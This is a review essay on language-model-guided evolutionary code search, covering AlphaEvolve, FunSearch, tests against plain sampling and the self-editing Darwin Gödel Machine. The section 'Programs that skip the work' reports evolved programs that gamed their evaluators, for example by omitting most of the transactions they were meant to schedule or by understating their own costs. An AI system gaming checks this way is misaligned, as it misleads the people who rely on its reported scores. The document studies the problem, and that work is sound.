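Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the approach in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They trained a language model on edits that programmers had made to public code, then used it as the mutation operator in MAP-Elites. Each candidate was a short Python program that built a two-dimensional walking robot. The search started from a few hand-written programs and produced hundreds of thousands of working ones, although the model had not seen this kind of robot in training. The researchers then used the results to train a model that could design robots directly.

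FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2023, applied the idea to open mathematical problems. One was the cap set problem, which resembles the card game Set. Each card has four attributes, each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if, on each attribute, they are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no sets, and the largest has 20 of the 81 cards. Mathematicians want to find the largest size for any number of attributes, but they know it exactly only up to six.

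In FunSearch's work on cap sets, the language model wrote only the function that assigns each card a priority. The researchers wrote the rest of the program, which goes through the cards in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a triple. With eight attributes there are 6,561 cards, and one of the model's functions led to a cap set of 512. The largest known before was 496. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe this as solving the cap set problem, which overstates the result because nobody has shown that 512 is the maximum.

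Searching for a program that builds an object can work better than searching for the object itself. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain why with the example of a network of 50 points that should have as many links as possible but no triangles or four-sided loops. The best network has a short description in code, and many different programs can generate it. A search that changes one link at a time can get stuck on countless mediocre networks. Many of those may have no short description, so a search among programs is less likely to get stuck on them.

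According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), FunSearch could evolve only one function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from the language model. Its successor, the AlphaEvolve system, can rewrite files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples. It also works better with stronger language models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

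### How AlphaEvolve works

A user of AlphaEvolve starts with a complete program, which can be very simple, and uses special comments to mark the parts the system may change. The user also writes an evaluator, which runs each candidate program and returns one or more scores.

In each round, AlphaEvolve picks a parent program and a few others as inspiration from a database of earlier programs. It prompts a language model with their code and scores, plus any equations or papers the user has supplied, and asks for an improvement. The model replies with edits, each with a passage of existing code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the evaluator on the new program, and stores the program and its score in the database. The database uses ideas from MAP-Elites and from methods that keep several separate populations, so it preserves variety as well as high scores.

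Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier program with 79.6% accuracy and the current one with 86.2%. The model suggests doubling the number of blocks in the network and replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, because AdamW is usually better. A random edit would almost never make both changes and leave the program working. But the preference for AdamW comes from human research, not from the scores of earlier programs in the search.

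AlphaEvolve can also evolve some of the instructions in its prompts, which it keeps in a separate database. This changes part of the variation step, so it is a limited case of evolution improving its own search, but the language models stay the same during a run. In the 2025 experiments, a fast version of Gemini supplied most of the ideas, and a stronger, slower one occasionally supplied better ones. Novikov and colleagues report worse results when they used only a small model, left the background information out of the prompts, or always started from the same program.

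To save computing time, AlphaEvolve can run a series of increasingly difficult tests and drop weak candidates early. Because it needs relatively few candidates, Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on each one.

### The results Google reported in 2025

Google published the mathematical constructions from the 2025 results, so anyone can check them, but only Google can check the gains in its own data centres and software.

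| Result | Before | With AlphaEvolve | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4×4 complex matrices | 49 multiplications | 48 | Anyone |
| Equal spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | Anyone |
| Upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem | 0.380926 | 0.380924 | Anyone |
| Data-centre scheduling | Google's earlier rule | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | Google |
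| Matrix routine for training Gemini | Rule designed by experts | 23% faster, cutting training time by 1% | Google |
| FlashAttention, a routine used in many language models | Compiler's version | 32% faster | Google |

The matrix result attracted the most attention. The school method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting each 4×4 matrix into four 2×2 blocks and applying his method both to the blocks and within them takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but Novikov and colleagues point out that those can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's method can, and for matrices with 1,024 rows and columns it would need about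 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

AlphaEvolve produced the program that found the 48-step method. It started with a standard program that searches for such methods by gradient descent, and improved it over 15 mutations. Some of the changes added noise, and others pushed the numbers towards integers and half-integers so that rounding would give an exact method. The evaluator scored each program on the fewest multiplications it reached and on how many of its random starts reached that number. A program could therefore score better by becoming more reliable, before it broke any record. The bit-string search needed this kind of partial credit. The evolved programs improved on the best known methods for 14 matrix sizes, but only matched the record of 23 multiplications for 3×3 matrices.

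Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the matched results may already be optimal. For most problems, AlphaEvolve again evolved search programs, each of which had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. Early programs tended to make large improvements to poor constructions, while later ones specialised in fine adjustments.

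In Google's data centres, a scheduler called Borg assigns jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more jobs even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula for ranking the available machines. If a job would use a fraction *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

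Borg favours the machine with the highest score. If the job would take half the processor capacity and half the memory on one machine, the score is −3. If it would take half the processor capacity but only a tenth of the memory on another, the score is −5.8. The formula therefore favours machines on which the job would use similar shares of both resources. AlphaEvolve tested candidates in a simulator with past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then checked the winner on newer workloads before installing it across Google's data centres.

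The matrix routine used to train Gemini divides large matrices into pieces, and AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for choosing the size of the pieces. Novikov and colleagues ran the search on half of a collection of real matrix sizes and kept the other half for testing. The new rule sped up the routine by 23% and cut total training time by 1%, so the routine must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

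These figures are plausible, especially since Google tested both rules on data the search had not used. But Google chose which successes to publish, and its two accounts differ slightly. Novikov and colleagues write that engineers used to spend several months tuning such a routine, while the public announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the time as weeks. The announcement also presents a simplified chip circuit as a contribution to Google's hardware, without mentioning that other design software independently found the same simplification.

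### A wider test on mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several. Two of the four researchers, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, had already suggested many of the problems in Google's first report, so the test was not an independent replication. But the four researchers report the failures and acknowledge that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with conventional methods. The main advantage was speed, since preparing a problem took at most a few hours on average.

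In a harder version of the task, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that works for every size of a problem, not just one. It found a general construction for a finite geometry problem. Another Google system, Deep Think, proved the construction correct, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form a computer could check. AlphaEvolve's construction for a related problem inspired a new paper by Tao.

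Georgiev and colleagues also compared a strong language model with one that cost about 15 to 30 times less per word. On an easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many attempts but still cost far less overall, and a few dollars were enough to beat the published record. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions. Using only the strong model was sometimes worse than mixing in a cheaper one, perhaps because the weaker model's suggestions added variety.

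In tests, AlphaEvolve worked best when the score rose smoothly as solutions improved, and it sometimes did poorly otherwise. The choice of evaluator had a large effect on the results.

### Records in 2026

In August 2026, AlphaEvolve contributed to a new bound on the speed of matrix multiplication. The number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices grows roughly as *n*<sup>ω</sup> for large *n*, and nobody knows the exact value of ω. The 48-step method implies that ω is at most about 2.79, but theoretical methods that are faster only for enormous matrices give much lower bounds. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*.

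About 60% of this improvement came before Dupont and colleagues used AlphaEvolve. They had reformulated the optimisation problem so that they could solve a version with 7 million parameters instead of 25,000. AlphaEvolve then improved their optimisation program, and each candidate program took about five hours to test on one graphics processor. They checked the final bound with exact arithmetic and plan to release the code for this check. Their gain is similar in size to most improvements since 1990, but they expect larger ones to need new mathematical ideas.

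Outside Google, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve. Their problem is to place as many ones as possible in a grid without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine crossings. They found a grid of 11 rows and 21 columns with 116 ones. Other mathematicians had already proved that no such grid of that size can have more, so this settled the question. They settled two other sizes the same way and set lower bounds for 41 more, at a cost of $15 to $30 per size. On seven sizes with known answers, the search found the best possible grid for only four.

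Bhan and colleagues designed the score to reward near misses. Each program produced two grids. If the first followed the rule, it earned points for its ones, plus a large bonus for matching or beating the best grid so far. The second could break the rule and still earn up to half a point for having fewer violations than expected for its number of ones. They also had to discourage the language model from writing programs that relied entirely on random search.

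A new record can owe more to the starting program than to evolution. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes a system that beat ten records for fitting circles into a square, with language-model costs of only $27.72. The simple program that started the search had already beaten all ten before the language model changed anything. Sander's totals imply that this program accounts for at least three-quarters of the overall gain. The old records were probably weak, at least for these numbers of circles.

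Google's more recent claims are harder to assess because they come from a round-up that lists only successes and gives few details of the tests. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%, and that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. AlphaEvolve has been available to all Google Cloud customers since July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, 2026).

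### What people still supply

For each problem, people choose the goal, write the evaluator and the starting program, and decide which code may change. They also choose what kind of program to evolve, such as one that builds a solution directly or one that searches for one. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the language models, the program database and the prompt system among the parts Google provides, and the evaluator as the customer's responsibility.

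Writing a first evaluator may take only hours, but finding out what it should reward can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

A Google DeepMind team faced similar choices when it used AlphaEvolve on a safety problem. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks using a probe, a small classifier that reads Gemini's internal activity. They gave AlphaEvolve an existing design and scored each new design on missed attacks and false alarms. AlphaEvolve found one that outperformed the existing designs, though the team describes the results as early.

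The evaluator had to train every candidate probe before scoring it. Training on long prompts would have taken more than ten times as much computation, so Kramár and colleagues used shorter ones, even though handling long prompts was the main problem they wanted to solve. They also ran AlphaEvolve early in the project, before they had decided how to weigh missed attacks against false alarms, so the search optimised a somewhat different score from the one they later used. The probe they feature in their main comparison was one of their own designs.

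The need for an automatic test rules out many important problems. Novikov and colleagues exclude any task that requires manual experiments, and much of biology and chemistry requires them unless a good simulator exists. Even an automatic test can be too slow. If each test takes 100 hours of computing, testing 1,000 candidates would take more than 11 years on a single machine. Novikov and colleagues sometimes ask a language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as the simplicity of a program. This could extend the method to other problems, but the search might then find programs that get high grades from the model without being better.

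The compute needed for testing also matters when the candidates are parts of AI systems. ASI-Evolve, a 2026 system, searches over network architectures, training data and training algorithms. To measure the effect of any of these, an evaluator has to train a model. Training small models takes less compute, but an improvement on a small model may disappear on a large one, as happened in the search that produced Lion.

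## Tests of evolutionary search against plain sampling

A language model can write a good program without any evolution, so the model may account for most of the results of a system like AlphaEvolve. The simplest test is plain sampling, in which the same model writes many programs, each from scratch rather than from an earlier one, and the same evaluator scores them to find the best.

Several groups compared evolutionary search with plain sampling in 2026. Plain sampling came close to evolution on many tasks, but evolution kept a clear lead on some, and the size of that lead depended on the model. Most of what evolution adds seems to come from inheritance, meaning editing a good earlier program instead of starting again. Archives, separate populations and elaborate rules for choosing parents have added much less.

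### Two simple baselines at $20 a problem

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. They used nine mathematical problems from Google's 2025 report on AlphaEvolve. Each method used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, with a budget of $20 per problem.

The first method was plain sampling, with about 2,000 programs per problem. In the second, conditioned sampling, the model wrote 20 programs, then was given three of them, with their scores, each time it wrote one of the next 20. The three were chosen at random from the programs that ran successfully, so the method had inheritance but did not favour high scores. After ten rounds, the process started again from scratch.

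| Problem | Plain sampling | Conditioned sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
| Heilbronn problem, 11 points (higher) | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher) | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
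| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower) | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |

Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have affected these counts. They don't seem to have handicapped ShinkaEvolve, though, since one of its developers helped with the runs and they adjusted its default settings, which were not competitive with the baselines.

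The results were much the same on ten programming-contest problems, where each method could write 50 programs. Both baselines, plain sampling and conditioned sampling, beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of them. In ten machine-learning competitions, conditioned sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, on six, but plain sampling beat it on only two. The model's first programs for these competitions almost never ran, so both baselines needed an extra step in which the model debugged its code.

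### How much depends on the problem statement

One of the nine problems asks for a function that makes a certain number as small as possible. In the version AlphaEvolve used, a program could build the function only from four standard polynomials. The best known value was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed four more polynomials and rescaled all eight to avoid numerical errors. With the same budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. Restating the problem lowered the value by 0.0039, compared with 0.0002 from searching the original version.

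Narrowing a problem had the opposite effect. When the radius of each circle in the packing problem was capped at 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514. In each case, the researchers set the limit on what any search could find, and none of the systems could change it.

Hints in the prompt also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes hints such as putting larger circles in the centre and using a particular optimisation library. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three without them. The same hints made the baselines worse, lowering the score of plain sampling from 2.632 to 2.626 and that of conditioned sampling from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct its particular mistakes. When two papers use different prompts, the better score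 may therefore come from the prompt.

### Scores that reflect luck

Selection works badly when scores are noisy. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on scaffolds, the code and prompts around a language model that turn it into an agent. Each search method designed scaffolds to help a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, answer questions from the AIME mathematics competition. The searches scored each scaffold by asking each of the 30 questions from 2024 three times. The researchers then tested the winning scaffolds on the 2025 questions.

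The winning scaffolds lost more than 10% in accuracy on the new questions, whether they came from evolution or plain sampling. All of them did worse there than a simple majority vote, which takes the model's most common answer after five or ten tries at the same question. The vote's accuracy fell by only about 5%. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that would have affected the vote too. With so few questions, the top scaffold out of 50 or more is likely to have scored well by luck. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising scaffolds more thoroughly before choosing, plain sampling found one about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

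Luck can also decide which search method appears best. *Evolution or Illusion?*, by Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) at IBM, compared three systems on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each system on each task. The systems were OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its rule for choosing parents; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search during the run. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data to many places at low cost, EvoX had the worst average result from a single run but the best result when only the best of 40 runs counted. OpenEvolve fell from second place to last. Most papers report between one and three runs, so their rankings may be unreliable.

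### Paying both sides in tokens

Researchers usually compare methods by allowing each the same number of candidate programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) instead counts tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. It uses the records of 600 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, covering the same three systems and five tasks.

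A plain sample used 4,000 to 6,000 tokens because its prompt contained only the task. An evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 because its prompt also contained the program to edit and others from the archive, and these programs grew during a run. On average, an evolved candidate used about six times as many tokens as a plain sample. Token use also differed among the evolutionary systems, by a factor of up to 1.9 on the same task.

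The researchers then gave sampling the same number of tokens as evolution and removed programs that scored well without doing the task. Of the 15 combinations of task and system, evolution led by 5% or less in 12, including one in which sampling was slightly ahead. It led by 23 to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. This asks for an arrangement of points in a triangle that makes the smallest triangle between any three of them as large as possible. Oved and colleagues repeated parts of the test with two other models:

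| Task | Evolution's lead with GPT-5 mini | With Claude Haiku 4.5 | With Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 23 to 28% | 17 to 26% | not tested |
| Circle packing | 1 to 4% | 1 to 7% | not tested |
| Cloudcast | −1 to 5% | not tested | 53 to 59% |
| Transaction scheduling | 2 to 4% | not tested | 15 to 25% |
| PRISM, scheduling for language-model servers | 0% | not tested | 6 to 15% |

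They conclude that evolution's advantage "largely vanishes" when both methods use the same number of tokens, but this describes GPT-5 mini better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, on which evolution led by an average of 30%. With GPT-5 mini, evolution's average lead was 9% with equal numbers of candidates and 7% with equal numbers of tokens. Matching tokens gave plain sampling six times as many samples, but this helped little because sampling had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of the number of samples added nothing on circle packing and at most 3.6% on any task.

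The comparison ended while evolution was still improving, because the researchers had only enough samples to match about a fifth of the tokens in the evolutionary runs. They acknowledge that this cut-off favours sampling, so evolution's true lead is probably larger than they measured.

A small percentage lead can also matter a great deal on circle packing, where AlphaEvolve beat the previous record of 2.634 by less than 0.1%. When evolution is at about 2.63, a 4% lead puts sampling at roughly 2.53, so plain sampling with GPT-5 mini would not have come close to a record. It did reach 2.632 with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro in the test by Gideoni and colleagues.

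### Programs that skip the work

The highest score in the IBM tests came from a program that left out 297 of the 300 transactions it was supposed to schedule. The task was to put each of three batches of 100 transactions in an order that finishes quickly. The evaluator checked the order but not whether every transaction was in it. The program, AdaEvolve's best, scheduled one transaction from each batch and scored 21,277, while the best complete schedule, from EvoX, scored 4,386. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 transactions.

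Only three of the 120 runs on this task ended with such a program. But the comparison keeps the best result from many runs, so those three made AdaEvolve look five times as good as sampling. When Oved and colleagues reran the programs and counted only complete schedules, AdaEvolve's lead fell to 2%.

Inheritance can spread this kind of flaw, because a program that exploits the evaluator scores highly, becomes a parent and passes the exploit to its children. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all exploited the same gap. The Cloudcast evaluator also had a gap, which one winning program exploited by understating its own costs. On PRISM, the researchers screened out invalid programs that would otherwise have won 22 of 120 runs, including one that served 2% of requests. They found no such programs on circle packing or the Heilbronn problem, where the evaluators check the finished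 arrangement directly.

A program can also do the whole task and still fit the test too closely. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) rescored programs evolved for programming-contest problems on tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems they studied had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's score on the public tests rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

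### Keeping only the best program

In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) tested inheritance without the other parts of an evolutionary algorithm. Their method, hill sampling, stores a single program. In each round, a language model writes 64 or 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if the edit scores at least as well. This is close to the one-parent search in the bit-string example, except that a language model makes the mutations. For comparison, they had the same model make the same number of edits, always to the original program.

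Hill sampling did best on circle packing and on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, but made no difference on the problem about sums and differences of sets. On the Erdős problem, it slightly beat AlphaEvolve's result after 12 hours on eight graphics processors. Beck and colleagues matched the number of edits, not the number of tokens. But each prompt contained only one program in both cases, so token use probably differed less than in the IBM tests.

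They then added features of larger systems on the Erdős problem, including several parents at once, extra parents chosen for variety, separate subpopulations, and showing the model the output of its code. None helped significantly, and most made the results worse. They chose this problem because it needed the fewest rounds. Variety could therefore still matter in longer searches, where a single program is more likely to get stuck.

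Beck and colleagues also claim a new circle-packing record, but it beats the best earlier published result by less than one part in 100 million. They acknowledge that at this precision, even the order in which a computer adds numbers can determine whether a packing is valid.

The problem about sets again shows how much the setup matters. The starting program searched only whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets can contain numbers in the millions. All the methods stopped at about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. Beck and colleagues reached 99% after removing the starting program and telling a different model roughly how large the sets should be.

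A further test used an evolution strategy to change the language model's weights during the search. This raised the average score of its programs but lowered the best score, which is what matters for a discovery. Adding random noise to the weights without learning gave better results, and plain sampling from the unchanged model did better still.

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) also found that a simple loop worked best for finding recurring patterns in DNA. He had built an agent that writes a hypothesis, predicts the result, tests its code and explains any difference. He then compared ten versions of the loop with independent sampling, and seven did no better. The full system did worse than sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version gave the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt. Smith wrote down the comparison plan beforehand,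 but he was one researcher testing his own system on one main task.

### What changes during a run

Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 runs by four systems, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, to see where the improvements came from. Each run had 100 rounds, but the final program was usually only four to six edits away from the starting one. Most other candidates were on dead-end branches. About 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines deleted from the same lineage, typically about five rounds earlier.

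The model most often adjusted numerical settings, but its edits were more likely to raise the score when they added an outside library, made the code more efficient or changed its structure.

An ordinary tuning program could often replace the later steps of an evolutionary search. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numerical settings automatically, with 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program of the whole run. In one case, on the Heilbronn problem, evolution had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning an earlier program gave 0.886. The tuning still depended on the earlier steps of evolution, which had found the structure of these programs.

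In another test, a language model received the exact prompts behind 36 breakthroughs, ten times each. It almost never reproduced the original program, but its new programs typically reached about three-quarters of the original score. A good parent program in the prompt therefore makes good new programs fairly likely, and a breakthrough does not depend entirely on one lucky reply.

### Which tasks reward inheritance

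A simple calculation shows when inheritance should pay. Suppose that a good solution needs several separate improvements, and that the model has a one in ten chance of making each one in any attempt. A plain sample has to contain all of them at once. With inheritance, the search can keep each improvement and look for the next, as long as each one raises the score. If an evolved candidate costs as much as six samples, the expected costs are:

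| Improvements needed | Plain samples | Evolved candidates | Cost of evolution, in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 | 180 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40 | 240 |

Under these assumptions, sampling is more efficient when a task needs one or two improvements, and evolution is far more efficient when it needs three or more. A stronger model moves this boundary because it makes more of the improvements in a single attempt.

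The test results roughly fit this pattern. On PRISM, GPT-5 mini could write a program from scratch that was as good as the evolved ones, so there was nothing to build on. Oved and colleagues attribute evolution's lead on the Heilbronn problem to a long series of possible improvements. In tests by Gideoni and colleagues, conditioned sampling beat plain sampling on the same problem, 0.0365 to 0.0334, even though it chose parents at random. AlphaEvolve's 48-step matrix method also came at the end of a long series of edits.

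Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse when every edit started from the same program, which is also evidence that inheritance helps. But tests of this kind usually allow both methods the same number of candidates, which gives evolutionary search more tokens.

AlphaEvolve's biggest lead over the baselines is on the sphere problem, where it reached 593 and the baselines reached 438. It is hard to say how much of this lead comes from inheritance, because ShinkaEvolve also has inheritance and reached only 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, and its programs could usually build on the best construction so far. The known record was already 592, and Gideoni and colleagues note that language models often try to build an answer to this problem directly instead of extending a known one.

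Larger budgets might favour evolution, since sampling levelled off first in the IBM tests, but Gideoni and colleagues expect simple methods to remain competitive. They cite a later study of mathematical proofs in which a very simple evolutionary system did about as well as AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. That system still used inheritance, so its result is evidence against the need for complex machinery rather than against evolution. Evolution can also level off. In Sander's circle-packing search, the first $5 of edits raised the total score from 59.39 to 59.96, and the remaining $23 raised it to 59.98.

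## The Darwin Gödel Machine and agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve and similar systems evolve programs that solve an outside problem, such as packing circles, while the system that writes the edits stays much the same. Since 2025, several groups have tried to evolve that system too. The scaffold around a coding agent's language model is ordinary code, so the agent can edit it, and a better agent might then make better edits.

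The best-known system of this kind, the Darwin Gödel Machine, raised its score on a standard programming benchmark from 20% to 50% in 80 rounds without changing its language model. Later systems have scored higher, and one learned ways of improving agents that also worked on a new kind of task. But there is still no good evidence that each generation improves faster than the one before.

### From proof to testing

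In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had proposed evolving variation operators in 1987, described a more ambitious design called the Gödel machine. He named it after Kurt Gödel, who had shown how formal statements can refer to themselves. The machine works on a problem and also searches for proofs about its own code. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), it may change its software, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the change is beneficial. A change is beneficial if it raises expected utility, a measure of success that someone has to define beforehand.

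Nobody has built a practical version, because the required proofs are infeasible for any useful system. To prove that a tool for running tests would improve it, for example, a coding agent would need a mathematical account of how its language model will respond to the tool and of the tasks it will face. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. They consider such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system.

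The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its own code and then tests the result. It gives up the guarantee that every change is an improvement, and relies on an archive of earlier agents to recover from bad changes.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The archive starts with one deliberately basic agent. The agent has one tool for running commands and another that can only display or overwrite whole files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, writes the agent's edits.

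The system begins each round by choosing a parent. It is more likely to choose agents with higher benchmark scores and fewer working children. If two agents have no working children, the system is about ten times as likely to choose one that solves 50% of the tasks as one that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children and the other still has none, the system is about equally likely to choose either.

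Another model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a software issue for a human programmer. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, and the copy becomes the child.

The evaluator first gives the child ten programming tasks to check that it can still edit code. Children that pass get up to 50 more, and on the harder of the two benchmarks the most promising get a further 140. A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. About half of the children entered the archive.

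Zhang and colleagues chose a programming benchmark because editing a scaffold is a programming task. They assume that an agent that does better on the benchmark will also be better at editing itself. A programming benchmark would be a poor guide to most forms of self-improvement.

### What 80 rounds achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent has to fix reported problems in real Python projects, often by changing several files. Polyglot has smaller exercises in languages such as C++, Rust and Python.

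On SWE-bench, the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50% of the tasks, about as many as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced. It did worse than the leading closed systems. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of the difference is probably luck, since the best agent was selected for its score on those 50 tasks.

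Most of the useful changes were features that a human programmer might have added. The agents gained the ability to view part of a file and to replace a piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and used another call to a language model to choose the best. One agent's new text-replacement tool was so useful that many later agents descended from that agent.

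Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system switched off:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the starting agent made every edit, the system still achieved about 60% of the full gain, so most of the gain did not depend on agents becoming better editors. Better editing seems to account for much of the rest. The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it was an especially weak comparison because it had to continue from its latest working agent, however bad. A fairer comparison is the version that always edited the best agent. Choosing parents more widely beat that version by about ten points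 on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their own parents.

The SWE-bench result comes from a single run, which took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the full system's lead there is probably not due to chance.

However, the versions did not have equal budgets. The version without self-improvement and the version without an archive each cost about $10,000 to run on SWE-bench. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, and 51% of the full system's agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in each of the other two. The full system therefore had more working agents to test and choose from. Better editing partly explains this, but a comparison at equal cost, like those between evolution and plain sampling, would show how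 much of the lead remains.

### Improving the scaffold or the model

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes two ways to improve a language-model agent. One is to change the model's weights through training, which is slower but more lasting and can help with many kinds of task. The other is to change the scaffold around the model, which is usually faster and easier to undo. A new scaffold can add better tools, a memory of earlier attempts or a second try, but the agent still depends on the same model to use them well.

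The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues tested how useful its new scaffolds were with other models:

| Benchmark and model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the new scaffold helped both models, and it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet even more than it helped the model used in the search. On Polyglot, where the search had used OpenAI's o3-mini to test its agents, the scaffold raised the Claude models' scores by only about a point. Zhang and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but the Polyglot figures offer little support for that.

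In the same tests, switching to a newer model raised the Polyglot score more than self-editing did. With o3-mini, 80 rounds of self-editing raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Putting Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the unchanged starting agent raised it to 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues accept that simpler scaffolds can be enough for newer models on current benchmarks, but they expect harder work to still require tools, memory and checking.

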